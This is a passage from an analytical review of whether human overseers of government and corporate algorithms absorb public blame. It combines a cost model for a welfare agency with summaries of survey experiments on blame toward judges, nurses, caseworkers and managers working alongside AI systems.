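| L | loss the failure would bring the agency's leaders | £5 million |
| s | share of that loss the overseer takes from them | 0.6 |
| w | the overseer's yearly pay | £60,000 |
| N | decisions per year | 10,000 |
| d | extra errors she introduces per decision | 0.002 |
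| h | harm per error | £400 |

The left side is the blame she can expect to take in the leaders' place in an average year, and the right side is what she costs. L covers more than money, since a scandal can end careers and lose elections. One way to express L in pounds is to ask how much of the agency's budget its leaders would give up to avoid the scandal. That figure could be far higher than what they would pay themselves, because they would be spending public money to prevent a partly personal loss.

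With these values, the overseer would take £3 million of the loss if the program failed publicly. Her 20 extra errors a year cost citizens £8,000, bringing her total annual cost to £68,000. That is about 2.3% of £3 million, so the leaders gain by keeping her if they expect a public failure more often than about once in 44 years. An agency that ignores the harm to citizens counts only her pay, which lowers the threshold to 2%, or once in 50 years.

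The two thresholds are close because she makes few errors and each does little harm. If each error cost a family £4,000, perhaps because they fell behind on rent, the harm would come to £80,000 a year. An agency that counted this harm would need a failure risk above 4.7% to justify the post, while one that ignored it would still need only 2%. If the risk were between those figures, only the agency that ignored the harm would keep her.

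The inequality doesn't include the time she has for each finding. If the agency doubled her caseload, it would get the same protection for the same salary, as long as people still believed she had reviewed the findings. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a reviewer who approves 300 proposals a day from an AI agent that services loans, which leaves about a minute and a half for each. It says that an organisation that relies on such a reviewer "has designed for blame rather than for control".

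Other models of replacing staff with software treat risk differently. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, Banerjee and Singh (2026) model an organisation that gives each task to a human or an AI system, whichever costs less after adding the cost of risk, including risk to its reputation. A person can therefore keep a task that software would do more cheaply if risk were ignored. But the model compares two ways of doing the same task, and it leaves out political and legal reactions to AI. In the welfare agency, the program does the work in either case, and the leaders are deciding whether to pay for a person to oversee it.

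### How much blame the overseer can really take

The result depends heavily on s, the share of the loss that the overseer takes. If s is zero, the left side of the inequality is zero, and blame gives the agency no reason to keep her, however likely a failure is. She would then have to justify her post by improving accuracy. At £400 per error, she would need to prevent at least 150 more errors a year than she introduced, or 1.5 for every 100 decisions, to cover her pay.

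There is reason to think s is often above zero. According to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), policies that require human oversight shift responsibility from agency leaders and software vendors to the people who operate the system. Austria's public employment service, for example, used an algorithm to help decide what support job seekers should get. The service praised the algorithm for its objectivity and precision, but when the public raised concerns, it called the algorithm a "second opinion" that a human had to review. By making both claims, leaders can take credit for the software's successes and blame staff for its failures.

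However, software can take blame too. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) describes how people who don't know whom to blame may blame the computer, and how engineers can excuse individual errors by pointing out that the system stayed within its expected error rate. So s should count only the blame the overseer takes beyond what the program would have taken without her. If the program alone would have taken half of the 60%, s falls to 0.3 and the threshold rises to 4.5%.

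The overseer may also pass some blame back by pointing out that she followed the program's recommendation. The economist Alex Albright has a theory that recommendations make errors less damaging to judges in this way. Passing blame back would reduce s further, unless she alone made the decision under the agency's rules.

The law limits how much of the financial loss the overseer can take on. Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for harm its employees do in the course of their work. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) notes that companies generally can't avoid liability by blaming an employee's decision. If £2 million of the £5 million loss is compensation, the agency pays that part whoever signed the findings. The overseer can take on 60% of only the remaining £3 million, and the threshold becomes 3.8%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that no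 court has yet divided responsibility between an AI agent's principal (the organisation it acts for) and the person who reviews its output, so in those cases the agency can only estimate even the legal share.

Shifting blame can also backfire. *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* (Miller and Reeves 2022) reports survey experiments in which elected executives who accepted blame during a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it, mainly because people saw them as better leaders. A minister who publicly blamed a caseworker might lose more than she saved, which would make s negative. But an overseer can be useful even if the minister says nothing, for example if a journalist finds the overseer's name on the letters and writes about her.

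### Who pays when the blame moves

Suppose the chance of a public failure is 3% a year. The overseer then takes an average of £90,000 of blame a year from the leaders, which leaves them £22,000 better off after her £68,000 cost. The £90,000 is a transfer, because she bears a loss that the leaders would have borne. The public still pays her salary and suffers from her extra errors.

If she understood the risk and could bargain over it, she would ask to be paid for it. If the blame would hurt her as much as it would have hurt the leaders, she would want another £90,000 a year. Her pay would rise to £150,000, and the agency would be £68,000 worse off than with no overseer. In that case, the agency gains from keeping her only because it doesn't pay her in full for the risk. That changes if blame would hurt her much less than it would hurt the leaders. If a scandal would cost a caseworker £200,000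 in lost earnings, for example, £6,000 a year would cover her expected loss, and the leaders would still come out ahead.

Some workers probably are paid for bearing the risk of a bad judgement. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) uses the term "accountability labor" for work that people value because the worker bears that risk. The law protects some of this work by requiring a licensed professional to take responsibility even when she uses AI, but a benefits caseworker has no licence that would let her charge more for doing so. Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, suggest that pay will increasingly depend on how much risk a worker can absorb, but they offer this as a hypothesis. Their index of which jobs AI could take over can't confirm it, because they built in the assumption that a serious risk of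 litigation limits automation.

A transfer of blame can still benefit the public if it makes someone more careful. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) separates who is liable after a failure from what prevents harmful actions, and liability helps with prevention only when it leads an organisation to adopt preventive controls. An overseer who feared blame and could open the bank records would have a reason to read them. She might then prevent more errors than she caused, and d would become negative. The overseer in the example can't open them, so fear gives her a reason to worry or resign but doesn't help her find mistakes.

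With an overseer to share the blame, the leaders have less reason to be careful. Suppose the chance of failure is 4% a year and thorough testing, at £80,000 a year, would halve it. Without an overseer, testing cuts the leaders' average losses by £100,000 a year, so they pay for it. If an overseer takes 60% of any loss, testing cuts their losses by only £40,000, so they don't. Keeping her and skipping the tests costs them £148,000 a year in total, compared with £180,000 for testing without her. They therefore choose the overseer, which makes a public failure twice as likely as it would be with testing.

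Kroll and colleagues describe a similar substitution, in which organisations leave workers to judge how to use a tool instead of analysing whether it suits the job. In their example, a medical chatbot recommends a medicine that the patient shouldn't take, and the nurse gets the blame for not catching the error. The hospital's managers then have little reason to ask whether they should have bought the chatbot.

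### What evidence could fill in the numbers

Experiments are the best way to estimate s, because researchers can describe the same failure to different people, with and without an overseer or with and without a program, and ask whom they blame. When *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) appeared, little research had examined how delegating to a machine changes the blame or praise a person receives. But answers about an imaginary case can't show how much a real scandal harms a minister.

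Observing judges and caseworkers helps estimate d, because it can show whether their overrides correct more errors than they introduce. Inquiry records help estimate s, L and h, because they show who lost a job after a real failure and how the failure harmed the leaders and the victims. They are a poor guide to p, since nobody holds an inquiry into a program that worked or one whose errors stayed hidden. Surveys can help estimate L if people say they would be angrier about a failure in which no human took part. Staffing records supply w and N. The rules show whether managers have a choice, since an agency that must keep a human reviewer by law may never make this calculation. Philosophical argument can't supply any of these numbers, but it bears on whether the overseer deserves the blame that s measures.

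Even with accurate numbers, we couldn't tell why an agency kept the post. Hinterleitner and Sager point out that officials can use existing arrangements to avoid blame, so a post that protects them may not have been created for that purpose. Leaders also respond to the threat they perceive, which may be larger or smaller than the real one. Hinterleitner and Sager suggest comparing policy areas that differ in their risk of blame. Child protection, for example, attracts far more public anger than parking permits. If agencies kept more overseers in child protection even where those overseers corrected no more errors, fear of blame would be a plausible explanation. The comparison would also have to allow for h, since a mistake about a child's safety does much more harm than a mistake about a parking permit.

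## Experiments on whether an algorithm shields the official who uses it

An agency's leaders may be able to shift blame onto software or onto a human overseer. Which protects them better depends partly on how readily the public blames software. Researchers test this with survey experiments, in which participants read a short fictional case, called a vignette, and rate how much blame the people in it deserve. Each participant reads a randomly chosen version of the case. The versions differ in one detail, such as whether a program advised the official, so any difference between the groups' average ratings that is too large to be due to chance should come from that detail.

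### A judge whose decision ends in a death

The legal scholar Harry Surden expects judges to use risk scores to shield themselves from blame, because critics could point to the score if a judge released a high-risk defendant who then committed a crime. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested whether the American public assigns blame this way.

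In their vignette, a judge grants probation to a defendant in a repeat drunk-driving case, and the defendant is later involved in another drunk-driving accident, which kills a pedestrian. Only the advice varied across the seven versions. In one, the judge decided alone. In the other six, the judge had advice from an algorithm designed by computer scientists and criminal justice experts, from an experienced probation officer, or from both. The advice was either probation, which the judge agreed with, or prison, which the judge overrode.

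Ozer and colleagues registered three hypotheses before they analysed the answers. They expected a judge who relied on the algorithm to get less blame than one who decided alone, and a judge who disregarded it to get more. They expected a probation officer's advice to reduce blame about as much as the algorithm's. They also expected advice from both to reduce blame more than advice from either alone.

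The researchers pooled answers from two samples, of 923 and 1,842 people, that matched the demographics of the United States. They converted participants' blame ratings from a 1-to-10 scale to a 0-to-1 scale. Judges who agreed with the algorithm drew about 9% more blame than judges who decided alone, and judges who overrode it drew about 6% more. These percentages are shares of the whole scale, so even the 9% increase is less than one point on the original scale. Judges who agreed with both advisers drew 5.3% more blame, although the third hypothesis had predicted that they would get the largest reduction. The differences between the advisers were not statistically significant.

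Neither the algorithm nor the probation officer shielded the judge from blame. Participants blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they didn't blame the judge any less. The model in the previous section, however, treats the loss from a scandal as a fixed amount that the leaders and the overseer divide between them. If people can blame one more party without blaming the others any less, adding an overseer might protect the leaders less than the model assumes.

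The effects were small, and Ozer and colleagues warn against making much of them. The advice had no effect on how likely participants were to vote for the judge. In March 2022 the researchers ran a second study with 1,423 new participants and three versions: the judge alone, the judge agreeing with the algorithm, and the judge overriding it. Blame again rose slightly with advice, but the increases were too small to distinguish from chance. If participants were split about evenly among the versions, the study would very probably have detected an increase as large as the earlier 9%, so that figure was probably too high. Together, the two studies suggest that an algorithm's advice barely changes how much the public blames a judge.

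### Trust in experts and giving up one's own judgement

An average effect close to zero can hide opposite reactions, so the second study measured how much participants trusted seven kinds of expert. When the judge decided alone, this trust made no difference to blame. When the judge overrode the algorithm, participants who trusted experts most placed about 33% more blame on the judge than those who trusted them least. When the judge agreed with the algorithm, they placed about 17% less, but the link between trust and blame was not statistically significant in this case.

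Surden's prediction about overriding therefore seems right for some people. Only those with the highest trust in experts, a minority of the sample, blamed the overriding judge more than they would have blamed a judge who had no advice. Many of the others may have thought it reasonable to ignore the algorithm. In the first study, people who trusted algorithms also seemed to blame a judge less for agreeing with the algorithm, but the effect fell just short of statistical significance.

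The other explanation is that agreement might increase blame because people think a judge who follows a program has failed to do the job, even if the program is good. The researchers asked participants whether the decision had reflected the judge's own evaluation or the adviser's, and whose it should have reflected. Participants who read that the judge had agreed with the algorithm were more likely to think the judge should have relied more on his or her own judgement, and people who thought so assigned more blame. One participant commented about judges that "they hold the office".

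Trust in experts is a moderator, a trait people bring with them that changes how they react. The belief that the judge gave up his or her own judgement is a mediator, because the story produces it and it then affects blame. About 66% of the effect of agreeing with the algorithm passed through this belief, but the whole effect was only about 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1, of which the belief accounted for 0.017. Ozer and colleagues add that mediation results are easily distorted by other factors and that theirs were not especially robust. Participants also answered knowing that a pedestrian had died, which makes it easy to think that the judge should have known better.

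The data didn't support a third possibility, that advice makes people expect more accurate decisions and so makes them harsher when a decision goes wrong. People who expected the judge to be right did assign more blame, but the algorithm's advice didn't raise that expectation.

If people do blame officials for giving up their judgement, an overseer who signs whatever the program produces is more exposed to blame than she may think. But a judge has the authority to decide and is supposed to take time over it, while a caseworker given twenty seconds per file didn't choose to give up her judgement. The experiment doesn't show whether people would excuse the caseworker if they knew how little time she had, or blame her anyway because her name is on the letter.

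### Public bodies that let a program decide

An office whose staff the public never sees might escape blame more easily than a judge. In *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) ran a survey experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands, comparing how much responsibility they assigned to a public organisation for discrimination by humans and by algorithms. Participants did not hold the organisation to a lower standard when an algorithm had discriminated.

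This fits Busuioc's earlier argument that responsibility stays with human actors. It also suggests that a program deflects little blame from the organisation that uses it, so the program would only slightly reduce an overseer's value as a shield.

Participants assigned more responsibility when the organisation had developed the algorithm itself than when the algorithm came from outside. Alon-Barkat and colleagues warn that outsourcing could therefore weaken accountability. A benefits office that buys a faulty program still chooses the supplier, sets the income limit and sends the refusals. If the public holds it less responsible than an office that wrote the same program, it has a reason, unrelated to quality or cost, to buy from a supplier.

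### What contracting out does to blame

Governments used contractors long before algorithms, and researchers have tested whether hiring them shields politicians from blame. James, Jilke and colleagues (2016), in *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure*, asked 1,000 people in England to imagine living in a place called Normaltown. Participants saw three photographs of badly maintained streets, which they rated on average below 9 out of 100 for quality. They then read one of four descriptions of who managed street maintenance and rated, from 0 to 100, how much the local politicians were to blame.

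| Who managed the streets | Average blame on politicians |
|---|---|
| No information | 75.4 |
| A unit inside the local government | 76.4 |
| A private firm under contract | 77.9 |
| The politicians themselves | 80.6 |

Participants blamed politicians most when the politicians managed the work themselves, about 5 points more than when participants were told nothing about the arrangement. Neither an internal unit nor a private firm reduced blame compared with telling participants nothing. Compared with politicians managing the work, handing it to an internal unit cut blame by 4.16 points, while the 2.7-point reduction from a private firm was not statistically significant. James and colleagues suggest that people blamed the politicians for choosing a private firm. However, the two reductions don't differ significantly, so the experiment can't establish that a unit protects politicians better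 than a firm does.

*A cross-cultural replication of "citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure"* (2025) repeated the experiment with 3,600 participants, including people in Hong Kong and South Korea, and found that contracting out to a private company did reduce blame on politicians, though the effects were typically weaker in East Asia. Marvel and Girth (2015) found only mixed support for the theory that people blame politicians less when a contractor provides the service, or when more links separate the politicians from the provider. Contracting out probably protects politicians somewhat in some places, but not reliably.

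The English figures suggest that such protection is small, since politicians got about 5% less blame when an internal unit managed the streets than when they did so themselves. If the overseer in the previous section's example took only 5% of the leaders' loss instead of 60%, the agency would gain from keeping her only if it expected a public failure more often than about once in four years, rather than once in 44. This comparison is crude because survey ratings don't measure the loss of a career, and experiments on overseers measure her share more directly. Even a small reduction in blame can help a politician. James and colleagues point out that people usually complain or vote in protest only when they are very dissatisfied, so a reduction of a few points could keep some of them below that level.

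Keeping the work in-house increased responsibility in the Dutch results and reduced blame in the English ones, but the two concern different targets. The Dutch participants judged the whole organisation, which includes the people who wrote its algorithm. The English participants judged the politicians, and an internal unit puts public managers between the politicians and the potholes. In both cases, people may have assigned more blame to whoever seemed to have more control over what went wrong.

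### Weaker outrage at a company's algorithm

The protective effect of software is clearer in research on companies. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, report eight studies on hiring discrimination. In a typical vignette, an audit finds that a technology company hires almost no women as software engineers. The cause is the first stage of hiring, where either a human resources specialist or a self-learning algorithm rates each application from one to five stars and systematically rates women lower.

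In the main test of outrage, 770 participants rated how angry, outraged and disgusted they were by the discrimination on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 73 when the specialist had discriminated and 61 when the algorithm had. Participants also thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice, and this difference statistically accounted for the whole gap in outrage. When women are given low scores, most people find it easier to believe that a person dislikes women than that a program does.

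The first 240 participants in this study showed no statistically significant difference in outrage, and the researchers then recruited more. This can produce false positives, but they registered the extension, and the result remained significant after a correction for the extra test. They also found the effect in five further studies covering race, age and gender. In the largest, with 1,503 people in the United Kingdom, the gap was smaller than in the main study. The finding that people are less outraged seems solid, although the size of the effect varies.

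Bigman and colleagues also found that people were less likely to hold a company responsible or legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated. Companies also got less credit when an algorithm reduced gender inequality than when their employees did. If Weaver is right that officials fear blame more than they value credit, a public agency might willingly give up some credit to avoid some blame.

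### Why the results differ

Part of the difference comes from what went wrong in each story. Outrage at discrimination depends heavily on motive, and replacing a recruiter with a program removes the suspected motive. In the drunk-driving vignette, the judge may have been careless or too trusting, but nothing suggests that the judge wanted anyone to die, so there is no suspected bad motive for an algorithm to remove.

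The algorithm's role also differed between the experiments. In the hiring study it replaced the person who scored the applicants. In the probation study it only gave advice and the judge always made the decision, so participants could easily blame the judge for the death with or without the algorithm. An algorithm may therefore protect an organisation most when it replaces a person completely, and protect an official least when the official can still reject its advice.

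Neither point explains why the Dutch participants differed from those in the company studies, since both groups judged discrimination and compared humans with algorithms. The company studies found less responsibility as well as less outrage, so the difference isn't explained by the fact that a person may be less angry at a program than at a sexist official and still think the organisation should answer for both. People may expect more from a public body, which acts in their name and which they often can't avoid by going elsewhere. Dutch participants may also think differently from the mostly American participants in the hiring studies, or the wording of the questions may have affected the results. An experiment that gave the same biased program to a company and to a benefits office in the same country could separate these explanations.

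If the company result carries over to public bodies, agencies would have a reason to remove the human overseer. Discrimination by a program would anger people less than discrimination by a caseworker, so an agency that feared a scandal might be safer with no caseworker involved. Agencies trying to avoid blame would then keep humans only for decisions where the public doesn't suspect prejudice, or where people strongly expect a person to decide.

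### What a vignette leaves out

The probation study covers only releases that end in harm. Ozer and colleagues couldn't test the opposite error, imprisoning someone who would not have offended, because nobody can know what a defendant in prison would have done if released. In public benefits, the most common complaint is likely to be that a program was too harsh and harmed the claimant. Other people may hardly notice such an error, and the claimant may blame the office far more than a stranger reading a paragraph about the case would.

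Participants in a vignette also know who decided and what the algorithm recommended. Real claimants usually get only a signed letter, and if it doesn't mention an algorithm, they can't blame one until somebody reveals that it was used. The agency will also give its own version of events, which could backfire if it deflects blame, as Miller and Reeves found with elected executives. Nowlan's *Judging the blame game* (2025) examines how citizens react to blame shifting in public service delivery.

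The press can change who gets the blame by choosing whom to write about. The finding that advice didn't change votes comes from people who had just read one short story about a judge, whereas a newspaper can print a real judge's name and photograph for weeks. A judge who worries about a campaign by a local paper might still follow the score, even if most readers would be no harsher on a judge who overrode it. This would help explain why lenient recommendations influenced judges in Alex Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky, although the public in these experiments did not blame judges any less for following one.

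Managers may also judge a caseworker differently than the public does. A manager who reviews her decision knows the office's procedures, may have approved the software, and can refuse her a promotion. He might treat agreement with the program as normal and ask her to justify only her overrides. Managers who have chosen to rely on a program may also resemble the participants with high trust in experts, who were most inclined to punish an override. If so, following the program could protect a caseworker from blame inside the agency but not outside it. Testing this would require managers as participants rather than a sample of the general public.

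Courts consider questions that a rating scale leaves out, such as whether the official took reasonable care and whether her conduct caused the harm. Following an approved tool might help her show that she took reasonable care. Ozer and colleagues cite a school therapist, quoted in *The New Yorker*, who said he would be unlikely to go against an AI system's finding that a student might be suicidal, because he could be liable. Surveys of public blame can't show whether his fear of a lawsuit was justified.

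Participants in a vignette study can't question the official, as a court can, so their ratings measure something close to a wish to see the official sanctioned and almost nothing about answerability. Ozer and colleagues conclude that judges need to be able to explain why an algorithm influenced them, but none of the seven versions of their story varied the explanation. The conclusion is still plausible, and a judge with a good explanation might well draw less blame than one who only repeats the score.

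## Experiments on how much blame falls on the human overseer

The experiments described so far mostly compared a decision made with a program to the same decision made without one. Other studies keep the program in every version of the story and vary what the human does, how much she can do, or what kind of machine she works with. They test Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone more directly and help estimate s, the share of the leaders' loss that an overseer takes on.

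### A nurse beside a triage system

*In the loop, out of sync* reports two experiments about a hospital that uses an AI system to decide how urgently arriving patients need treatment. The system wrongly gives low priority to a patient, who dies a preventable death. Participants rated the moral responsibility of the system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

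The first experiment had 260 participants, who each read one of three versions. In one, the nurse had to authorise the system's decisions (in the loop). In another, she stepped in only when necessary (on the loop). In the third, the hospital had effectively handed control to the system (out of the loop). Participants held the nurse far more responsible in the first two versions than in the third, with a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings) above 1.39. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average participant who read about an involved nurse gave her more blame than about 92% of those who read about an uninvolved one.

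A nurse who can stop a decision has some responsibility for letting it through, so that result alone doesn't show a crumple zone. But participants also blamed her about equally whether she was in the loop, authorising every decision, or on the loop, stepping in only when necessary. A nurse in the loop has at least seen the patient's classification, while a nurse on the loop may have had no reason to look at it. If an agency moved its caseworkers from signing letters to watching a screen of daily totals, they would have less control over each finding, but the public might blame them just as much when one went wrong.

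In the second experiment, with 520 participants, some of the stories featured a badly designed system that failed the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control. Participants who read about the bad design held the IT staff and the board more responsible, although the design explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings of the staff and 3% for the board. It made no detectable difference to the nurse's rating. Participants therefore still held the people behind the technology responsible, whereas in a full moral crumple zone those people would escape blame.

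An agency's leaders would want to know whether the nurse's presence reduced the blame on the board. In the first experiment it changed the ratings of the IT staff and the board, with d above 0.73, but it isn't clear from the abstract whether their blame rose or fell. If it fell, leaders elsewhere would have a reason to keep someone like her. The medical setting also limits the comparison. A preventable death provokes a stronger reaction than a stopped benefit, and people may expect a nurse to put a patient's safety above hospital procedure in a way they don't expect of a caseworker.

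People may blame an overseer even when they realise how little she can do. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* examined this for cars that partly drive themselves. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how responsible the driver, the car and the manufacturer were for a crash. They also rated how aware the driver would have been of the situation and whether the driver could have taken control. They blamed the driver most, even though they recognised that the automation had reduced the driver's ability to avoid the crash. So telling the public that a caseworker had twenty seconds per file might not clear her of blame. However, a caseworker doesn't choose the agency's software, whereas a driver usually chooses to switch the automation on.

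### A reviewer with less and less to do

The experiment closest to public administration is in Liu and Li (2026), *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*. Its 300 participants, aged 18 to 35 and without legal expertise, read about a legal decision that turned out badly because it gave too little weight to mitigating information. A human reviewer and an AI system had both worked on the decision, and participants rated each one's responsibility from 1 to 7.

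| What the AI did | What the reviewer did | Reviewer's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched and organised documents | Assessed the evidence and made the recommendation | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Drafted a recommendation with reasons | Could inspect the evidence and revise or reject the draft | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Did most of the analysis | Checked for obvious procedural errors and confirmed | 3.87 | 4.76 |

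The three versions correspond roughly to a caseworker who makes her own decisions, one who can override a draft, and a nominal overseer. Participants' ratings did vary with the reviewer's role, so the public may be less indifferent to it than the triage results suggest. But a reviewer who did little more than confirm still scored just below the middle of the scale. Measured from the bottom of the scale, her responsibility rating was about 63% of that given to a reviewer who had assessed the evidence herself. Ratings fell by 1.12 points when the reviewer worked from a draft, and by only a further 0.57 points when she also lost most of her power to judge the case.

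Liu and Li changed the AI's abilities, the reviewer's authority and her chances to intervene all at once, so the experiment can't show which change lowered the ratings. Their scale also combines blame with items such as a duty to prevent errors, and a participant could agree that the reviewer had such a duty without wanting her punished. The researchers kept poor records and couldn't reconstruct why they left out 18 of the 318 people they screened, though so few exclusions could hardly explain differences this large. A more serious limit for estimating s is that participants didn't rate the institution's leaders, so the study can't show whether a reviewer protects those leaders.

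### A program or a colleague as partner

A reviewer might attract less blame if she shared the work with another person instead of an AI system. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 1,801 English-speaking participants, reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*. In each story, a bank employee processed loan applications with either an AI system or another employee. The bank then found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending customers more than they could repay. The story didn't indicate which partner had caused the mistake, and participants used a slider to divide responsibility between the two.

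Participants gave a person who worked with an AI between 7 and 14 more points of blame, out of 100, than a person who worked with another human. For example, when a team had discriminated, they gave an employee called Jo 64 points if Jo's partner was an AI and 55 if it was a colleague. The pattern also held when the team made a minor error, putting the wrong file numbers on applications, and when participants imagined themselves as the employee. In the first experiment, they took 48 points on themselves when they worked with an AI and 41 when they worked with a colleague, although they could easily have shifted blame to the AI.

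Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to perceived autonomy. Participants thought the AI was less free than a colleague to choose its actions, and this belief accounted for about 44% of the effect in the experiment that measured it. Their beliefs about how much of a mind the AI had did not explain the effect. Apparently they saw the program as bound by its instructions and the employee as able to decide otherwise. But a caseworker who must clear a file every twenty seconds is also constrained. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that the effect might reverse if a story described the human as constrained by procedure, but they haven't tested this.

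The slider may exaggerate the result. Participants who thought the bank itself was at fault had no way to say so, and anyone reluctant to blame a machine had to blame the employee. When Ozer and colleagues had participants rate a judge separately, the ratings didn't differ significantly between judges advised by an algorithm and those advised by a probation officer. Nyilasy and colleagues also didn't register their hypotheses in advance, and all their stories took place in a bank. Still, the finding matters for agencies that replace a second official with software. If two caseworkers used to check a fraud finding together and software replaced one of them, the other would probably take a larger share of the blame, even if her own work hadn't changed.

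### What the overseer feels and what an onlooker sees

An overseer can prepare for blame only if she expects it. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied when overseers feel responsible. Their 274 participants monitored a simulated delivery drone in ten short videos. Each time the drone got into trouble, participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject all the options. There were six possible actions, but a simulated AI blocked those it classed as unsafe, leaving some participants with all six and others with four, two or one. In the last video, every action led to a crash so that everyone experienced a failure.

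Participants with a single option felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, and felt that they had contributed less to it and had understood less. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six, so one real alternative seems to have been enough to make people feel more responsible. Being formally able to refuse did not have the same effect. Participants with one option rejected it in only 22 of 700 decisions, probably because doing nothing would not have saved the drone. Faas and colleagues call this kind of option a pseudo-choice.

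The participants with one option also made the most accurate decisions, because the AI always left a correct action available in the first nine videos. Blocking some options but leaving a choice didn't improve accuracy. The safest arrangement in this experiment was therefore the one in which the overseer felt least responsible, and Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require an overseer in such cases.

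The participants were novices, no real drone was at risk, and they were rating themselves. A caseworker's feelings of responsibility also depend on her training and on knowing the people she decides about. But combined with the triage experiments, the result suggests that a nominal overseer may feel she is only passing on the program's decisions while outsiders treat those decisions as hers.

A laboratory study compared these two points of view directly. Douer and Meyer (2020), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, start with a formula for how much a person contributes when she decides with the help of an automated system:

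responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

X is the person's action and Y is the system's output. H(X) is the entropy of her actions, which measures how hard they are to predict, and H(X|Y) measures how hard they are to predict once the output is known. A caseworker who signs every draft scores 0, because the draft reveals what she will do, and one whose decisions are unrelated to the drafts scores 1. If the program drafts refusals for half of all claims and approvals for the rest, a caseworker who overrides one in twenty of each would score about 0.29, and one who overrides one in a hundred of each would score about 0.08. The score measures how much influence she has, not whether her overrides are right.

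In the study, 60 engineering students worked in pairs on a simulated factory inspection. One student used an alarm and the height of a rectangle on a screen to judge whether each item was defective, while the other sat behind and watched. Each pair did 100 trials with a good alarm, which caught 87% of the defects, and 100 with a poor one, which caught 69%. A perfectly rational inspector would have scored 12% on the formula with the good alarm and 69% with the poor one. The students scored 49% and 81%, so they relied on the good alarm much less than they should have.

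Afterwards both students rated the inspector's responsibility, meaning how much the inspector had contributed to the decisions, on a scale from 1 to 7. The inspectors gave themselves 4.5 with the poor alarm and 2.5 with the good one, while the observers gave them 4.2 and 3.1. The observers had watched every decision and its result and could tell which alarm was better, but they didn't lower their ratings enough to reflect the difference. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reported an earlier experiment that found no such gap when participants rated another person in the same situation as themselves. Having done the job may help people judge it fairly.

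The observer's position resembles that of a line manager, although factory inspection differs greatly from benefits decisions and contribution is not the same as blame. Douer and Meyer mention their own study of a factory control room, in which managers held operators more responsible for bad outcomes than was justified. A journalist or a tribunal would know much less than these students did about how good the system was. If overseers expect this kind of judgement, they have a reason to override a good system now and then to show that they did something, which would add to the extra errors (d in the model).

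### Whether blaming the machine spares the person

In the probation study, participants who blamed the algorithm did not blame the judge any less. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, got a different result in three studies with 628 participants. In their stories about driving, medicine and the military, a human and a machine acted independently. Participants put more blame on whichever had broken a norm, and this effect was as strong for machines as for humans. In the third study, blaming one reduced the blame for the other.

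The independence probably explains the difference. When two drivers collide, one driver's mistake is a reason to excuse the other. An overseer is more like the judge, because her job is to catch the program's mistakes, and each one she misses is also evidence against her.

If people blame those who break norms, as Meier and colleagues found, how much they blame an overseer will depend on which norm they apply to her. A caseworker who clears a file every twenty seconds has kept to her office's norm, but a claimant who was told by letter that an official reviewed the case will probably hold her to a stricter one.

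An agency could also try to draw blame towards the program by making it seem human. Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* reports three studies, with 180, 163 and 101 participants, about AI systems that did something plainly wrong. One story was based on Stanford Medical Center's 2020 vaccine plan, which gave doses to only 7 of more than 1,300 resident doctors. The centre's leaders attributed the oversight to "very complex algorithms". In the last two studies, participants who read about an AI with a name and hobbies blamed it more than other participants blamed an ordinary program.

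When Joo asked participants to divide 100% of the responsibility, the company's share fell as the AI's rose. When participants rated each party separately, no party other than the AI got significantly less blame. The effect in the last study was small and barely passed a one-sided statistical test, and the company still got more blame than the AI.

Making the AI seem more human reduced blame only for the company. In the last study's story, an AI showed violent cartoons to a three-year-old, and a management team made the final decisions with the algorithm about which videos were safe. That team is the closest counterpart to an overseer, and making the AI seem more human did not detectably reduce the blame on the team. A benefits office that gave its program a name and a friendly manner might therefore reduce the blame on itself a little, but it would not reduce the blame on its caseworkers.

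The choice between Joo's two ways of asking also affects the estimate of s. A slider or a set of percentages builds in the model's assumption that the loss is fixed, while separate ratings let total blame grow with the number of people involved. Real scandals probably have elements of both. A newspaper can criticise everyone, but the pressure on a minister may ease once somebody else has resigned.

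### Advisers who can take the blame

The studies above ask whom people blame, but *Managerial advice-taking*, by Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch, asks what people do when they know they can pass the blame on. The researchers recruited 225 managers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and kept the 143 who answered the comprehension questions correctly. Each manager played the head of a business unit that made walking aids and had to forecast the next year's sales. An adviser, either a marketing expert or an AI, supplied a forecast that the manager could correct. The forecast was bad in both cases because the researchers had chosen an unsuitable method for it.

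Managers earned slightly more if their forecast was accurate. If it missed by more than 10%, the board would question their competence and demand a written justification of at least 200 characters. The researchers exempted some managers from having to justify a forecast, however wrong it proved to be, if they had left the adviser's figure unchanged.

| Adviser | Could the manager pass on the blame? | Average correction to the forecast | Average error of the final forecast |
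|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing expert | No | 5.05% | 16.98% |
| Marketing expert | Yes | 2.76% | 18.40% |
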